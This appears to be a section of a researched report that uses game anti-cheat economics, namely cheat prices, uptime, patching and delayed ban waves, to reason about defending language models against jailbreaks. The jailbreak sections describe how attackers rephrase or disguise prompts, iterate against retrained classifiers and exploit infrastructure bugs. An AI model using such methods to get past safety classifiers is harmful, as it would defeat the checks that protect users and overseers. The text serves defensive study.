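Collins and colleagues measured anti-cheat strength by running 14 tests on each of eleven shooters between September and December 2023. They wrote harmless test code instead of using real cheats. The tests checked whether a game detected altered files, foreign code, analysis tools or an attempt to enter the kernel, and whether it banned accounts and collected hardware identifiers. They gave each game up to two full matches to react after each attempt. They then ranked the games, giving credit for both detection and harsher penalties, and converted the ranks to a scale from 0.1 to 0.9.

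The researchers calculated the mean cheat price for each game across 21 cheat shops. To measure uptime, they wrote a program that read the status pages of nine shops over 37 days and tracked 153 cheats. The table lists the games from the strongest anti-cheat to the weakest.

| Game | Mean uptime | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 50.0% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 87.7% | 9 |
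| Rainbow Six Siege | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied with Team Fortress 2) | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 98.0% | 3 |

Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1, with values near either end showing a close relationship. Stronger anti-cheat went with higher cheat prices (0.948) and lower cheat uptime (−0.765). The number of players had almost no relation to price (−0.101), so cheats for popular games were not noticeably more expensive.

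If everything else were equal, a cheat with Valorant's 50% uptime would take 72% longer to pay for itself than one with Counter-Strike 2's 86.2%. But if the seller doesn't extend subscriptions after outages, customers bear the loss by paying for days when the cheat doesn't work.

In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat stayed up throughout the 37 days, so a customer who picked the right product never had to stop cheating. Valorant's average cheat uptime of 50% therefore does not mean that cheating in it was impossible half the time. Sellers also write their own status pages, and a cheat they list as working may still get its users banned.

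In the same data, a small update to The Finals took half of the monitored cheats offline within a day. A few days later, a larger update whose notes mentioned anti-cheat changes took down five cheats, but all five were back within two to seven days. This suggests that the larger update only prompted another round of fixes by cheat developers. Valorant's low average is more promising because it covers the full 37 days, not just the period after one patch.

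### How far to trust the correlations

Eleven games is a small sample. If they were a random sample of shooters, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.81 to 0.99 for strength and price, and from −0.94 to −0.31 for strength and uptime. The correlation with price would be strong even at the bottom of its range, while the correlation with uptime could be anywhere from fairly weak to strong. But the researchers chose the most popular shooters, so the results may not hold for less popular ones.

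The strength scale is also partly arbitrary. A ranking gives the order of the games but not the distance between them, and a correlation coefficient depends on both. If the ten distinct ranks are spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the published uptimes give a correlation of about −0.68 instead of −0.765. Without Valorant, the correlation weakens to about −0.51, which could easily be chance with only ten games left.

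Among the six games in the middle of the ranking, cheat uptime tends to rise with anti-cheat strength, the opposite of the overall trend. Battlefield 2042 has the strongest anti-cheat of the six and the highest uptime, and Warzone has the weakest and the lowest. The overall result comes from the extremes, and at the weak end Team Fortress 2 and Battlefield 1 contribute only four cheats between them. The data are therefore much better evidence that Valorant's cheats are down unusually often than that each improvement in anti-cheat reduces uptime.

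Collins and colleagues tested only software on the player's computer. They did not test server-side analysis of players' behaviour, which Battlefield 1 mostly relies on, or whether a system recognises known cheats, so some games may have better defences than their ranks suggest. The ranking also mixes detection with punishment. Overwatch 2 did well partly because it bans accounts for lesser offences than other games do and asks for a new phone number for each account. Part of the link with price may therefore come from bans rather than harder programming.

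The correlation table also contains an error. It gives game age a correlation of 0.443 with price but −0.297 with anti-cheat strength. Price and strength are so closely correlated that these figures cannot both be right, and the figures for the number of cheats on sale have the same problem. The most likely explanation is that two signs are wrong, but the main results do not depend on them.

The correlation does not establish that strong anti-cheat makes cheats expensive. A company whose players care a lot about winning has more reason to invest in anti-cheat, and those players may also be willing to pay more for a cheat. The lack of a link with player numbers makes popularity a less likely explanation, but player numbers don't measure how much each player would pay. Still, higher development costs are a plausible reason for higher prices, and the correlation is hard to dismiss. Following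 one game before and after a change in its anti-cheat would be a better test, because its players would stay much the same.

### Higher prices and sellers' profits

Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* that cheaters "have to pay a lot more" in games with stronger defences. Buyers pay that higher price, and sellers may be no worse off.

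Of the two imaginary sellers, the one in the strongly defended game has fewer customers, less uptime and twelve times the development cost, but charges five times as much. After a year this seller has made $60,000, and the one in the weakly defended game has made $98,000. After two years the figures are $240,000 and $206,000. The strong defence makes the business riskier, but more profitable for a developer whose cheat survives for more than about 18 months.

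Driving out some sellers can help the rest. If a rival quits and its customers move to the seller in the strongly defended game, raising that seller's customers from 300 to 600, monthly income doubles and the break-even life falls from eight months to four. Something like this may have happened in League of Legends. In a */dev* post in August 2024, a few months after Riot brought its kernel anti-cheat to the game, mirageofpenguins reported that many cheat developers had quit while several carried on, but did not report what happened to the remaining sellers' income.

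Cheap cheats can be good business too. A support worker at one large provider told PC Gamer in 2014 that the provider earned about $1.25 million a year, mostly from people paying $10.95 a month. If everyone paid that price, it had about 9,500 customers at a time. The Birmingham estimates put the expensive Sky Cheats well ahead of EngineOwning in revenue, even though EngineOwning had more visitors and much lower prices. But they assume the same share of visitors buys from each shop, when higher prices probably put some people off.

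Subscription prices also exclude what buyers spend on hardware. Some cheats use a separate device to read the game's memory through direct memory access (DMA). PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) reported that after Riot acted against these devices in May 2026, it congratulated their owners on "a brand new $6k paperweight". A loss like that can deter buyers even though subscription prices don't reflect it.

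Cheat prices are a poor guide to how many people cheat, which is what matters to other players. In League of Legends, the number of devices used for scripting stayed almost constant through 2019, according to mirageofpenguins, even as some sellers charged up to $300. Most of those cheaters were using one stolen account after another, so they lost little when one was banned.

### Data for a similar study of jailbreaks

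A comparable study of jailbreaks would need a measure of how strong each model's safeguards are. Researchers could run the same tests on every model, but they should keep the test results separate from the data on how attackers fare, or the two will be guaranteed to agree. Few companies offer leading hosted models, so a comparison between providers would have even fewer than eleven cases. Following each provider through many versions of its models would give more cases, provided that providers publish the date of every change to their safeguards.

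Price would be harder to carry over from game cheats to jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks are free. The hours a skilled person needs to find a new one are a better measure of how hard discovery is. When people do charge, the price depends partly on where they sell. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) collected prices from hacking forums and found that more than 80% of the references to hacking tools were below $1,000. Prices were higher on a Russian market that admits only people who are active in related communities. A study of open forums alone would probably underestimate the price of the best private jailbreaks.

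A jailbreak's uptime is easier to measure than its price. Researchers could keep a collection of jailbreaks and try each one every day on every model, using the same prohibited questions. They would have to grade how useful the answers are, because a model may stop refusing and still give poor help. They would also have to add new jailbreaks as people share them and record the date each one stops working. The results would cover only public jailbreaks.

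Only the provider of a hosted model can count how often people used a jailbreak before the patch, how many accounts it banned and how many of the banned users came back, but outsiders can collect the prices of replacement accounts. It would also help to know how sales of jailbreaks relate to their use. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of an underground market for exploits, found a strong correlation between market activity around a flaw and the likelihood that attackers exploit it. Nobody can check whether the same is true of jailbreaks without matching forum posts to providers' logs.

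Finally, the data would have to come from attackers who are free to respond. A provider that tests a new safeguard on last year's jailbreaks learns how well it stops attacks designed to beat the old one. Jiang and colleagues found that this kind of test can lead a defender to choose the wrong defence. In one of their simulations, one patching rule was better by 3.0% of the baseline loss against replayed attacks, but the other was better by 4.7% once the attacker could adapt. A jailbreak study would therefore have to continue for several rounds after each change, and compare models with and without the change over the same months. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of cheaper automated search for a weaker safeguard, or a temporary lull in attacks for a stronger one.

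## Patching known attacks one at a time

The oldest defence against cheats is to block each one as it becomes known. AI companies do much the same when they retrain a model or a classifier on reported jailbreaks. Whether such a patch forces attackers to spend more effort depends on how much of their work it undoes and how soon the next patch follows.

### Signature detection

PunkBuster, VAC and BattlEye all began by searching players' computers for signatures of known cheats. One round of this goes through five steps.

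1. The company obtains the cheat. It can buy a subscription, or start from players whose results look impossible and find out what software they run.
2. An analyst looks for a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that appears in the cheat but not in innocent programs.
3. The company adds the pattern to a library that its anti-cheat software checks against each player's machine.
4. The software finds matches, and the company bans those accounts, either at once or after a deliberate delay.
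5. The cheat developer changes the code until the pattern no longer appears, tests the new version on a spare account, and sells it again.

In the second step, a short, general pattern catches many versions of a cheat but may also match an innocent program and get paying customers banned. A long, exact pattern is safer, but a small change to the cheat defeats it. The fifth step may not require changing the cheat itself. According to Ubisoft's *Understanding Anti-Cheat* (2021), resellers hide cheats that anti-cheat software already detects behind a new layer of protection.

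Ubisoft added the anti-cheat software BattlEye to its shooter Rainbow Six Siege in 2016. Ubisoft's *Dev Blog* (2020) explains that BattlEye bans players only for running software it recognises as a cheat, regardless of how well they play. A new cheat can therefore "cause havoc" until BattlEye adds it to its library. To shorten that period, Ubisoft was building statistical models to flag suspicious players, so that it could identify their software and report it to BattlEye. BattlEye banned 47,898 Siege accounts in the first half of 2020. By late 2021 Ubisoft was reporting more than 10,000 cheating bans a month. About 11% of its bans came from gameplay data and the rest from BattlEye.

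A company can also fix the flaw that a cheat uses. Siege used to trust each player's computer to report certain actions correctly, so a cheat could falsely report that its user was supposed to fly. When Ubisoft began checking those actions on its servers, every cheat that relied on that trust stopped working, including ones the company had never seen. After such a fix, developers have to look for a different flaw, whereas a signature stops only one product, and only until its developer disguises it. But some cheats don't depend on a flaw that can be fixed. A wallhack reads information that the client needs to draw the game, so the company usually has to recognise the wallhack itself.

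### When updates arrive and when they stop

A game update can stop cheats even if it contains no new signatures, because rebuilding the game moves the data that cheats read. That may be why the small update to The Finals took more of the monitored cheats offline than the later one with anti-cheat changes. The later update's effect wore off within a week. Collins and colleagues monitored cheats for 37 days, and the average cheat for The Finals was unavailable for about six of those days.

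How much a seller loses depends on how often this happens:

share of time offline = days offline after each update ÷ days between updates

If every update takes a cheat down for five days, the cheat is offline 36% of the time in a game that updates every two weeks, but only about 5% of the time in one that updates every three months. Ubisoft's *Player Protection Update* (2024) says that cheats for Siege were down for nearly a week at the start of a new season in September 2024, and that players reported far fewer cheaters. A Siege season lasts about three months, so an outage of that length covers only about 7% of it. Ubisoft was also adding protection with each smaller patch during the season.

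Around the turn of 2025, Riot Games accidentally tested what happens when new patches stop. The company releases no updates over its holiday break, so its anti-cheat team could not add new detections to Valorant, although the existing ones kept running. Phillip Koskinas, an engineer who writes as mirageofpenguins, reported in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that the share of ranked games with a cheater rose during the break and briefly reached 10% in Brazil. After updates resumed, it fell below 1% worldwide. Over the weekend of 10 to 13 January, Riot banned almost seven accounts a minute, or about 10,000 a day, its highest sustained rate on record for the game.

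Most of the cheats behind the Brazilian spike were pixelbots, crude programs that look for the outline of an enemy on the screen and move the mouse towards it. Koskinas says they are as easy to detect as they are to install. Regular updates had apparently been keeping them out of the game, and they spread quickly once the updates stopped.

The lack of updates was most likely the main cause, since the spikes matched the dates of the freeze almost exactly. The holidays may have contributed too, because people have more time to cheat when they are off school or work. Ubisoft's ban numbers jumped in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and again at the end of that school year. But honest players also have more free time during holidays, and Riot measured the share of games with a cheater, which would not necessarily rise if everyone played more. This is only one episode, reported by Riot itself.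 Riot planned to prepare surprise updates for future breaks.

The release schedule also mattered in League of Legends. Riot Games reported that scripters could play more than 45 games before a ban prior to Vanguard's arrival, and fewer than ten afterward. Riot attributed the drop partly to being able to ship new detections without waiting for game updates.

### A different build for every player

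An ordinary update gives every player the same new version of the game, so a cheat developer only has to repair the cheat once for all customers. Ubisoft tried to change this with QB, a system it introduced in Siege in late 2022. QB is an example of software diversification, which gives users different versions of a program that all do the same thing.

QB, the system Collins and colleagues described in their 2025 talk, keeps rearranging the memory and code of each player's copy of the game. The first patch arrives when a player first runs the game, and every patch also changes how the program decrypts its data. PC Gamer's *Ubisoft is smashing hackers by the thousands with 'QB'* reported that players had noticed small updates to Siege on Steam every few hours, with no visible change to the game.

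Diversification mainly adds work for sellers with many customers. Suppose a seller has 300 customers and needs two hours to adapt a cheat to a new build. After an ordinary update, the repair takes two hours in total. If every customer has a different build, it takes 600 hours, and the next round of patches makes that work useless. A seller with enough skill could instead write a cheat that finds the data by itself in any build. If that takes 400 hours, it saves 200 hours in the first round. Someone who cheats alone and adapts the cheat to one copy of the game still needs only two hours per round.

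Diversification should therefore drive out less skilled sellers and leave the better ones in business. The Siege case roughly fits this. SiegeGG's *Ubisoft admit increase in cheater activity in Rainbow Six Siege during Y9S2* relays an August 2024 post in which Ubisoft said QB had caused several cheat makers to stop producing for the game. Others eventually adapted, and Ubisoft conceded that QB "requires constant updating" and said it was already working on an expanded version.

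QB was already running when Collins and colleagues collected their uptime data, and it may also be why Siege was the only game in which no cheat worked throughout. Uptime varied less between cheats in Siege than in any other game with more than three cheats in the sample. Siege's average uptime was in the middle of the eleven games, so if QB was responsible, it spread the downtime across all sellers without making it especially long.

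Providers of hosted models could try something similar by putting differently trained classifiers in front of different accounts. A jailbreak posted on a forum would then work for some readers and fail for others, so fewer people could use it. The 2025 finding that a jailbreak for one company's model often fails on another's suggests that separately trained systems have partly different weaknesses. But classifiers that one company trains on the same data may share too many weaknesses for this to help, and the company would have to test each one.

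### Retraining on a few examples

When a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can add the prompt to its training data and teach the model or a classifier to refuse it. But the system may learn only the prompt's wording. It then works like an exact signature, and an attacker can get past it by rephrasing the prompt. OpenAI's late-2023 fix to GPT-3.5 partly had this weakness.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, looked for a way to stop a whole method of attack after seeing only a few examples. They argued that providers should watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, rather than count on a defence that resists everything. Their main addition was jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model summarises how an observed jailbreak works and writes about 1,000 imitations that use the same method for other harmful requests. The defence then learns from these imitations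 and from ordinary, harmless prompts.

Peng and colleagues took six known jailbreaking methods and prepared an altered variant of each, which they kept out of the defence's training data. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts. The researchers compared five ways of using the attack examples. In one, which is close to signature detection, a language model generates text patterns and the system blocks any prompt that matches. Another retrains the classifier.

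Given a single example of each method, both defences cut the success rate of further attacks by the same methods more than fifteenfold. The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the original methods by 99.6% and that of altered variants by 93.6%, while the text patterns lost much more of their effect on the variants. About 12% of all attacks, original and altered, got past a classifier retrained without imitations, compared with 1.3% for one retrained with the full set of imitations. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly.

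If a patch also covers unseen variants, an attacker can't get around it with a simple rewording and has to look for a new method. But Peng and colleagues fixed their variants in advance. A real attacker would try many changes, see which ones the new classifier missed, and continue from there. The researchers note that attackers who adapt to a specific defence have beaten many published ones, some within hours of release. They also expect that people who know how rapid response works may find ways to exploit it.

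Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. If nobody notices the first successful jailbreaks, the provider has no examples to imitate. Some attacks will also succeed before the patch, so they consider the method inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause great harm.

### Rapid response in a working product

Researchers have since tried to automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats prompts that look unlike its training data as possible new attacks and learns from them. In the tests, LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind absent from its training data. With the same training, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to block all attacks of a new kind, compared with four for LlamaGuard.

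The best evidence from real use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a safety classifier to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company used to handle each new threat by hand. Its security team found the attack, analysts examined it, annotators labelled new data, and engineers retrained the classifier. Each threat took 40 to 90 hours of work, spread over a few days to a couple of weeks, and the company could handle only three or four new threats a month.

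Since April 2026, AI agents have done most of this. People still confirm that a threat is real and supply a description with at least 30 examples. One agent works out what the examples have in common and generates about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. Some jailbreaks disguise a request in an unusual style, and the harmless conversations help keep the classifier from learning to block everything written in that style. A second agent checks the data and selects more of the kind the current classifier gets wrong. A third retrains the classifier, tests it, and decides whether it needs more work.

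An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a person having to take over. Sangfor would have dealt with six to eight in that time at its old pace. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor or did the research there, and a threat counted as dealt with when the classifier passed the company's own tests. The result shows that a company can make patches much faster, but it doesn't show how long attackers need to get around them.

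Some fixes may not need retraining. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) puts a small program around an existing classifier. The program uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate which decisions are likely to be wrong and corrects them. It caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the tested classifiers had missed. In a simulated deployment, it also repaired most drops in accuracy, leaving retraining for the rest. Each simulated attack campaign used a category of harm that was missing from the program's training, so the test is better evidence about new kinds of harmful content than about new ways of disguising it.

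Providers also have to patch ordinary software. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers for production use, bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. Such a bug is like the flaw that let Siege players fly, and fixing it stops everyone from exploiting it.

### Fixes that lapse

A fix can disappear when the provider replaces the model. Training against a jailbreak changes only the parameters of the model being trained, so a provider that trains the next model from scratch has to include the old jailbreaks again or teach the same refusals in some other way. A fix in a separate classifier is easier to keep, because the classifier can stay when the model changes. But a more capable model may understand disguised requests that its predecessor could not, and the old classifier may never have learned to block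 them.

There is little public evidence on how often this happens. The closest measurements are of how much earlier skill classifiers lose when they learn something new. After learning the new attacks, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of 85% on the kind of data it was first trained on, and LlamaGuard had 80%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's classifier kept its general ability through six rounds of updates, each starting from the previous version.

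Game companies have a similar problem when new code reopens an old hole. When players report a major new cheat, one of the first things Ubisoft checks is whether a recent update introduced the weakness. AI companies can keep every jailbreak they have patched and try them all on each new model before release. This would catch fixes that had stopped working completely, but a model that passed could still be vulnerable to variants. *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends regular attacks by human testers because a team that relies only on automated tests can end up with a defence fitted to those tests.

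### When discovery is slower than patching

Faster patches help only if the defender finds the attacks in time. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (October 2026), Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues worked out how the speeds of discovery and patching interact for software flaws. In their model, new flaws appear at random. The defender takes some time to discover each one, then queues it for a team that patches flaws one at a time. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaw too, and each active attacker draws in others. Each attacker leaves after exploiting the flaw once.

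Three rates determine the outcome:

- The attacker growth rate is the rate at which each attacker draws in others, minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave.
- The discovery rate is how quickly the defender notices a flaw.
- The effective patching rate is the number of flaws the team can patch in a given time, minus the number of new flaws that appear. This is the team's spare capacity, which determines how long a flaw waits in the queue.

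The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the discovery rate and the effective patching rate both exceed the attacker growth rate. The number of attackers grows exponentially while a flaw stays open, and the chance that it is still open shrinks exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time are exploited so many times that the average is infinite, even though most flaws may cause little trouble.

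Cosandal and colleagues then asked what happens if AI makes both sides twice as fast. The table's first two columns of figures show their example. The last column applies their formula to a case they did not report, in which attackers also exploit flaws and leave twice as fast.

| | Baseline | Both sides doubled | Attackers also leave twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth rate | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
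| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit | About 7 |

Doubling both sides favours the attacker here because the growth rate is the rate at which attackers draw in others (0.40) minus the rate at which they leave (0.25). Doubling only the first rate raises the difference from 0.15 to 0.55, more than three and a half times as much, while the discovery rate only doubles. Patching becomes six times as fast, but that doesn't help with flaws nobody has noticed. The defender would have to make discovery more than 2.2 times as fast to bring the average back under control.

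However, the result depends heavily on which rates AI changes. If attackers also exploit flaws and move on twice as fast, the expected number of exploits falls from the baseline of 34 to about seven. If every rate in the model doubles, including the rate at which new flaws appear, the number stays at 34 and everything happens in half the time. The example is a good reason not to assume that equal progress on both sides leaves the balance unchanged, but it is not evidence that AI will favour attackers.

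The model only partly fits jailbreaks. People copy working jailbreaks from one another, but each person can use one many times before stopping. Interest in a prompt also fades, as it did with most of the prompt families of 2023. Cosandal and colleagues analyse a second version of the model, in which a flaw attracts fewer new attackers over time. In that version, the expected number of exploits is always finite, even if the defender is slow.

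The point about bottlenecks applies more easily to jailbreaks. When the total capacity for discovery and patching is fixed, the best split in the model makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. Sangfor has cut its update time to less than a day, but it still relies largely on its security team and customers to notice new jailbreaks. A provider in that position would probably gain more from noticing attacks a week earlier than from cutting a few more hours from its update time.

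### Repairs that fail the next attack

Finding and patching attacks quickly still achieves little if each patch stops only the attack that prompted it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with AI agents on five ordinary software programs, whose flaws had no public description or fix. In one experiment, a defending agent tried to repair a program, an attacking agent responded, and the next round began from the repaired code. The defender submitted changes in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

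That number makes patching look worse than the experiment warrants. The attacker also won a round if the defender's changes broke the program or stopped it from building, so many of the losses may have been failed repairs that no one had to bypass. In separate tests on the same five programs, agents could hardly repair three of them, and those three account for 47 of the 117 rounds. The rounds were also not independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the new code and found another way in.

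A second measurement in the paper is more useful for judging how far a fix generalises. The researchers looked at 524 periods in which the code did not change and the original attack no longer worked. In 92 of them, or about 18%, at least one other attack they tried still worked. Some of the 92 were unfinished repairs, and untested attacks might have worked in the other periods. Still, stopping the known attack often stopped the other attacks they tried, which the 115 losses alone would not suggest.

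The attacking agent could also read every repair, whereas someone attacking a hosted model cannot read the provider's new classifier and learns only that a prompt has stopped working. This should make each new attempt slower, though automating the search can make up for some of the delay.

### What endless patching achieves

Patching can still be worthwhile even when every patch eventually fails. Riot's holiday break shows that patching keeps out people who would cheat if it were easy but will not pay much or work hard to do it. Patching public jailbreaks probably has the same effect, since someone whose copied prompt no longer works may give up.

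Constant patching can also help make a cheat business unprofitable. Late in 2024, one of the largest sellers of Siege cheats stopped selling them. Ubisoft's *Player Protection* (2025) reports that the seller's cheats had been offline or detected before it left, and that another major seller had been offline since updates earlier in the season. Reports of cheaters on PC had fallen by more than 40% from their peak in summer 2024 and by about 30% over the year. Reports also fell on the day each patch came out that season.

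Ubisoft had improved its detection at the same time, so the patches were not the only cause of the improvement. Ubisoft also does not say whether it adjusted the number of reports for the number of players. The company expected other cheat makers to try to fill the gap, and the contest continued. In 2026 Christopher Budgen, the game's live content director, told Stevivor that Ubisoft was adding tools such as secure boot, which checks a computer's software at startup. Ubisoft's *Rainbow Six Siege Community Checkpoint* (2026) announced more anti-cheat measures that August.

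Patches are less likely to drive out jailbreakers than to drive out cheat sellers, since most jailbreakers have no business to lose. The exception is the small group who rent out access to jailbroken commercial models, because a patch can interrupt the service their customers pay for.

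## Hiding from attackers what was detected

Attackers can get around a patch sooner if they can see when it acts. If a game company bans a cheater within minutes, the cheat's developer can change part of the cheat, log in with a new account and see whether the ban comes back. *Vanguard x VALORANT* (2024), by Jose Chavez, a data engineer on Riot's anti-cheat team, compares this to A/B testing, in which someone tries two versions of a product to see which does better. Chavez wrote that Riot can often recognise a cheater immediately but waits before banning. The delay slows the developer's tests and keeps the detection useful for longer.

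Suppose a cheat has 64 parts and Riot's software detects one of them. To find out which, the developer rewrites half of the parts and tries again. If the new version isn't banned, the detected part was in the rewritten half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this finds the part in six rounds, which take an hour at ten minutes a round, but six weeks if each ban comes a week later. A developer with 64 accounts could instead test 64 versions at once, each with a different part rewritten, and finish in a week, but would lose 63 accounts.

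An unpredictable ban delay is harder for a cheat developer to work around than a fixed one. An account that survives for three days may still be banned on the fourth, so the developer has to wait out the longest likely delay before selling that version of the cheat as safe.

Blocking a cheat outright has the same drawback as an instant ban. Koskinas wrote in January 2025 that blocking lets cheaters test one version after another until they find one that Riot doesn't recognise. Riot therefore lets some cheaters back in and hides or delays its response, which he admitted seems counterintuitive.

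When Valorant came to consoles in June 2024, Riot banned cheaters quickly, issuing the first ban within hours of launch. Cheaters on consoles use devices that make a mouse and keyboard appear to be a controller. Chavez reports that they were already trying to adapt during the launch weekend. This fits Riot's theory, but there was no comparison group of cheaters whose bans were delayed.

### Time-to-action and time-to-detection

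Riot uses two measures to manage this delay. Time-to-action is the number of games a cheater plays before being banned. Time-to-detection is the number of days a cheat, or an update to one, circulates before Riot can recognise it. In August 2024, mirageofpenguins explained how the team estimates time-to-detection. When the team ships a new detection, it looks at the combinations of account and computer that the detection identifies for the first time, and finds the oldest. If that combination first appeared 12 days earlier, the cheat has probably been around for about 12 days.

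After Vanguard cut time-to-action in League of Legends from more than 45 games to fewer than ten, mirageofpenguins called the remaining delay mostly deliberate. In Valorant, the median cheater completed six games in 2024. Koskinas called this the fastest Riot could act with current technology. That fits Chavez's account only if "fastest" includes the delay Riot chooses.

*How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (Koskinas, June 2026) puts the share of ranked PC matches with a cheater at about 0.7% across League of Legends and Valorant. In August 2024, Riot had found a scripter in one of every 200 ranked League of Legends games, or 0.5%. The two figures don't show that cheating has increased, because the older one covers only scripting in League of Legends.

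The two measures conflict. If Riot bans sooner, developers learn sooner that they need a new version, and Riot has to find that one too. A calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose each new version of a cheat goes undetected for five days, during which a cheater plays eight games a day. Once Riot can detect the cheat, it bans the cheater after either one game or six. The developer finds a way around the detection in five days if bans are quick and in 60 days if they are delayed, and then the cycle starts again.

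| | Ban after one game | Ban after six games |
|---|---|---|
| Games before the company recognises the cheat | 40 in 5 days | 40 in 5 days |
| Games afterwards, with a new account every two days | 2.5 in 5 days | 180 in 60 days |
| Average per cheater | 4.3 a day | 3.4 a day |
| Average with a new account every day | 4.5 a day | 6.2 a day |

Delaying bans reduces cheating if each cheater uses up an account every two days, but increases it if each uses up one a day. The break-even point is about one account every day and a half. Delayed bans therefore work best where getting a new account takes money or effort.

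The result also depends heavily on assuming that a delay makes a detection last twelve times as long. The drop in League of Legends can't test this, because Riot replaced its whole anti-cheat system at the same time. A company could test it by delaying bans for a random half of its new detections and comparing how long each half keeps working.

### Ban waves and hidden trust scores

In a ban wave, a company closes many accounts at once for cheating it recorded earlier. Valve has long done this with its anti-cheat system, VAC. According to the Valve Developer Community wiki page *Valve Anti-Cheat*, VAC flags an account as soon as it recognises a cheat but notifies the player only later, usually after a few days to a week. Valve waits so it can catch as many cheaters as possible.

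In 2018, TechSpot reported that VAC banned more than 28,500 accounts on one Wednesday and 61,423 the next day. On most days it banned between 1,000 and 2,000. Valve had probably identified a new cheat and then banned everyone who used it. Valve also keeps the reason for each ban secret. Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned* tells players that naming the software involved would only help cheat developers.

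Waves make it harder for a cheat developer to learn from bans. If customers ran several versions of a cheat during the week before a wave, the developer can't easily tell which version Valve recognised first or what gave it away. Waves also damage a seller's reputation. A seller can blame a single ban on a careless customer, but can hardly go on calling the cheat undetectable when hundreds of customers lose their accounts on the same day. Riot uses a monthly wave to ban users of DMA cheats, which can require more than $1,000 of hardware.

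Bans can also jump for reasons unrelated to hiding what was detected. In July 2024, Riot banned 35,000 League of Legends scripters in just under 48 hours because its anti-cheat team had returned from a week's holiday.

Blizzard bans accounts both in waves and continuously. In June 2020 it announced that it had closed or suspended more than 74,000 World of Warcraft accounts in a month, most of them for automated play. It banned some in a single batch and others at night or on weekends. Blizzard said it rarely discusses its methods because that helps people get around them. It also conceded that bans are a cost of doing business for organisations that run bots for profit.

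Bot farms can replace banned accounts quickly. Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2* quotes the game's developers as saying that players may see more bots after a ban wave than before it, because the farms start over with new accounts. Players then post videos of streams of bots crossing the game world. The developers said reports of these bots help them stop the farms' new method too. A ban wave may therefore do more to reveal the farms' next method than to reduce the number of bots.

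Valve has a less visible penalty in Counter-Strike 2. It gives each player a Trust Factor, a score based on past behaviour in the game and on Steam, Valve's online store, and tries to match players with similar scores. A suspected cheater may therefore play mostly with other suspects, without a ban to show that Valve noticed anything. Steam Support's *CS2* page says that players can't see their score and that Valve doesn't publish what goes into it.

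But the score isn't completely hidden. Players who queue together get matches based on the lowest score among them, and the game warns some of them if a teammate's score is much lower than theirs. A cheater with a trusted friend could use this warning as a rough test of their own score. Valve needs the warning for honest players, who otherwise wouldn't know why their matches got worse with a particular friend.

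### What honest players lose

While a company waits to ban a cheater, the cheater keeps playing. Valorant teams have five players, so a cheater who completes six games has faced 30 opponents, counting repeat meetings. According to Koskinas, some cheat developers also got their users to advertise on TikTok by playing with cheats that Riot already detected, to sell as many subscriptions as possible in the few games before the ban.

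Cheaters who expect a ban also cheat more blatantly, which Riot calls "ragehacking". A player who hopes to keep an account has a reason to aim only slightly better than a human, but one who expects to lose it after six games has no reason to hold back. The certainty of the ban causes this more than the delay does, but delaying the ban gives ragehackers more games to ruin.

Riot's server-side detection in Valorant, which judges only how someone plays, instantly bans most ragehackers (players who cheat blatantly). An instant ban reveals little to them, because anyone who wins by such huge margins already knows what looks suspicious. They can avoid detection only by playing less well, which is what Riot wants. Counter-Strike 2 similarly cancels a match as soon as VAC Live, which checks for cheating during play, finds a cheater. Delaying a ban is most useful when the detection depends on something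 the cheater doesn't know about and could easily change.

When Riot bans a cheater, its Ranked Rollback feature returns the rating points that opponents lost in matches against that player. Chavez announced the feature in September 2024 as work in progress, and Sportskeeda's *Valorant Ranked Rollbacks* (2025) dates its launch to 18 March 2025. Honest players who were placed on a cheater's team by chance keep the points they won, but Riot bans players who deliberately team up with cheaters. League of Legends began similar refunds in 2025, according to Riot's developer series.

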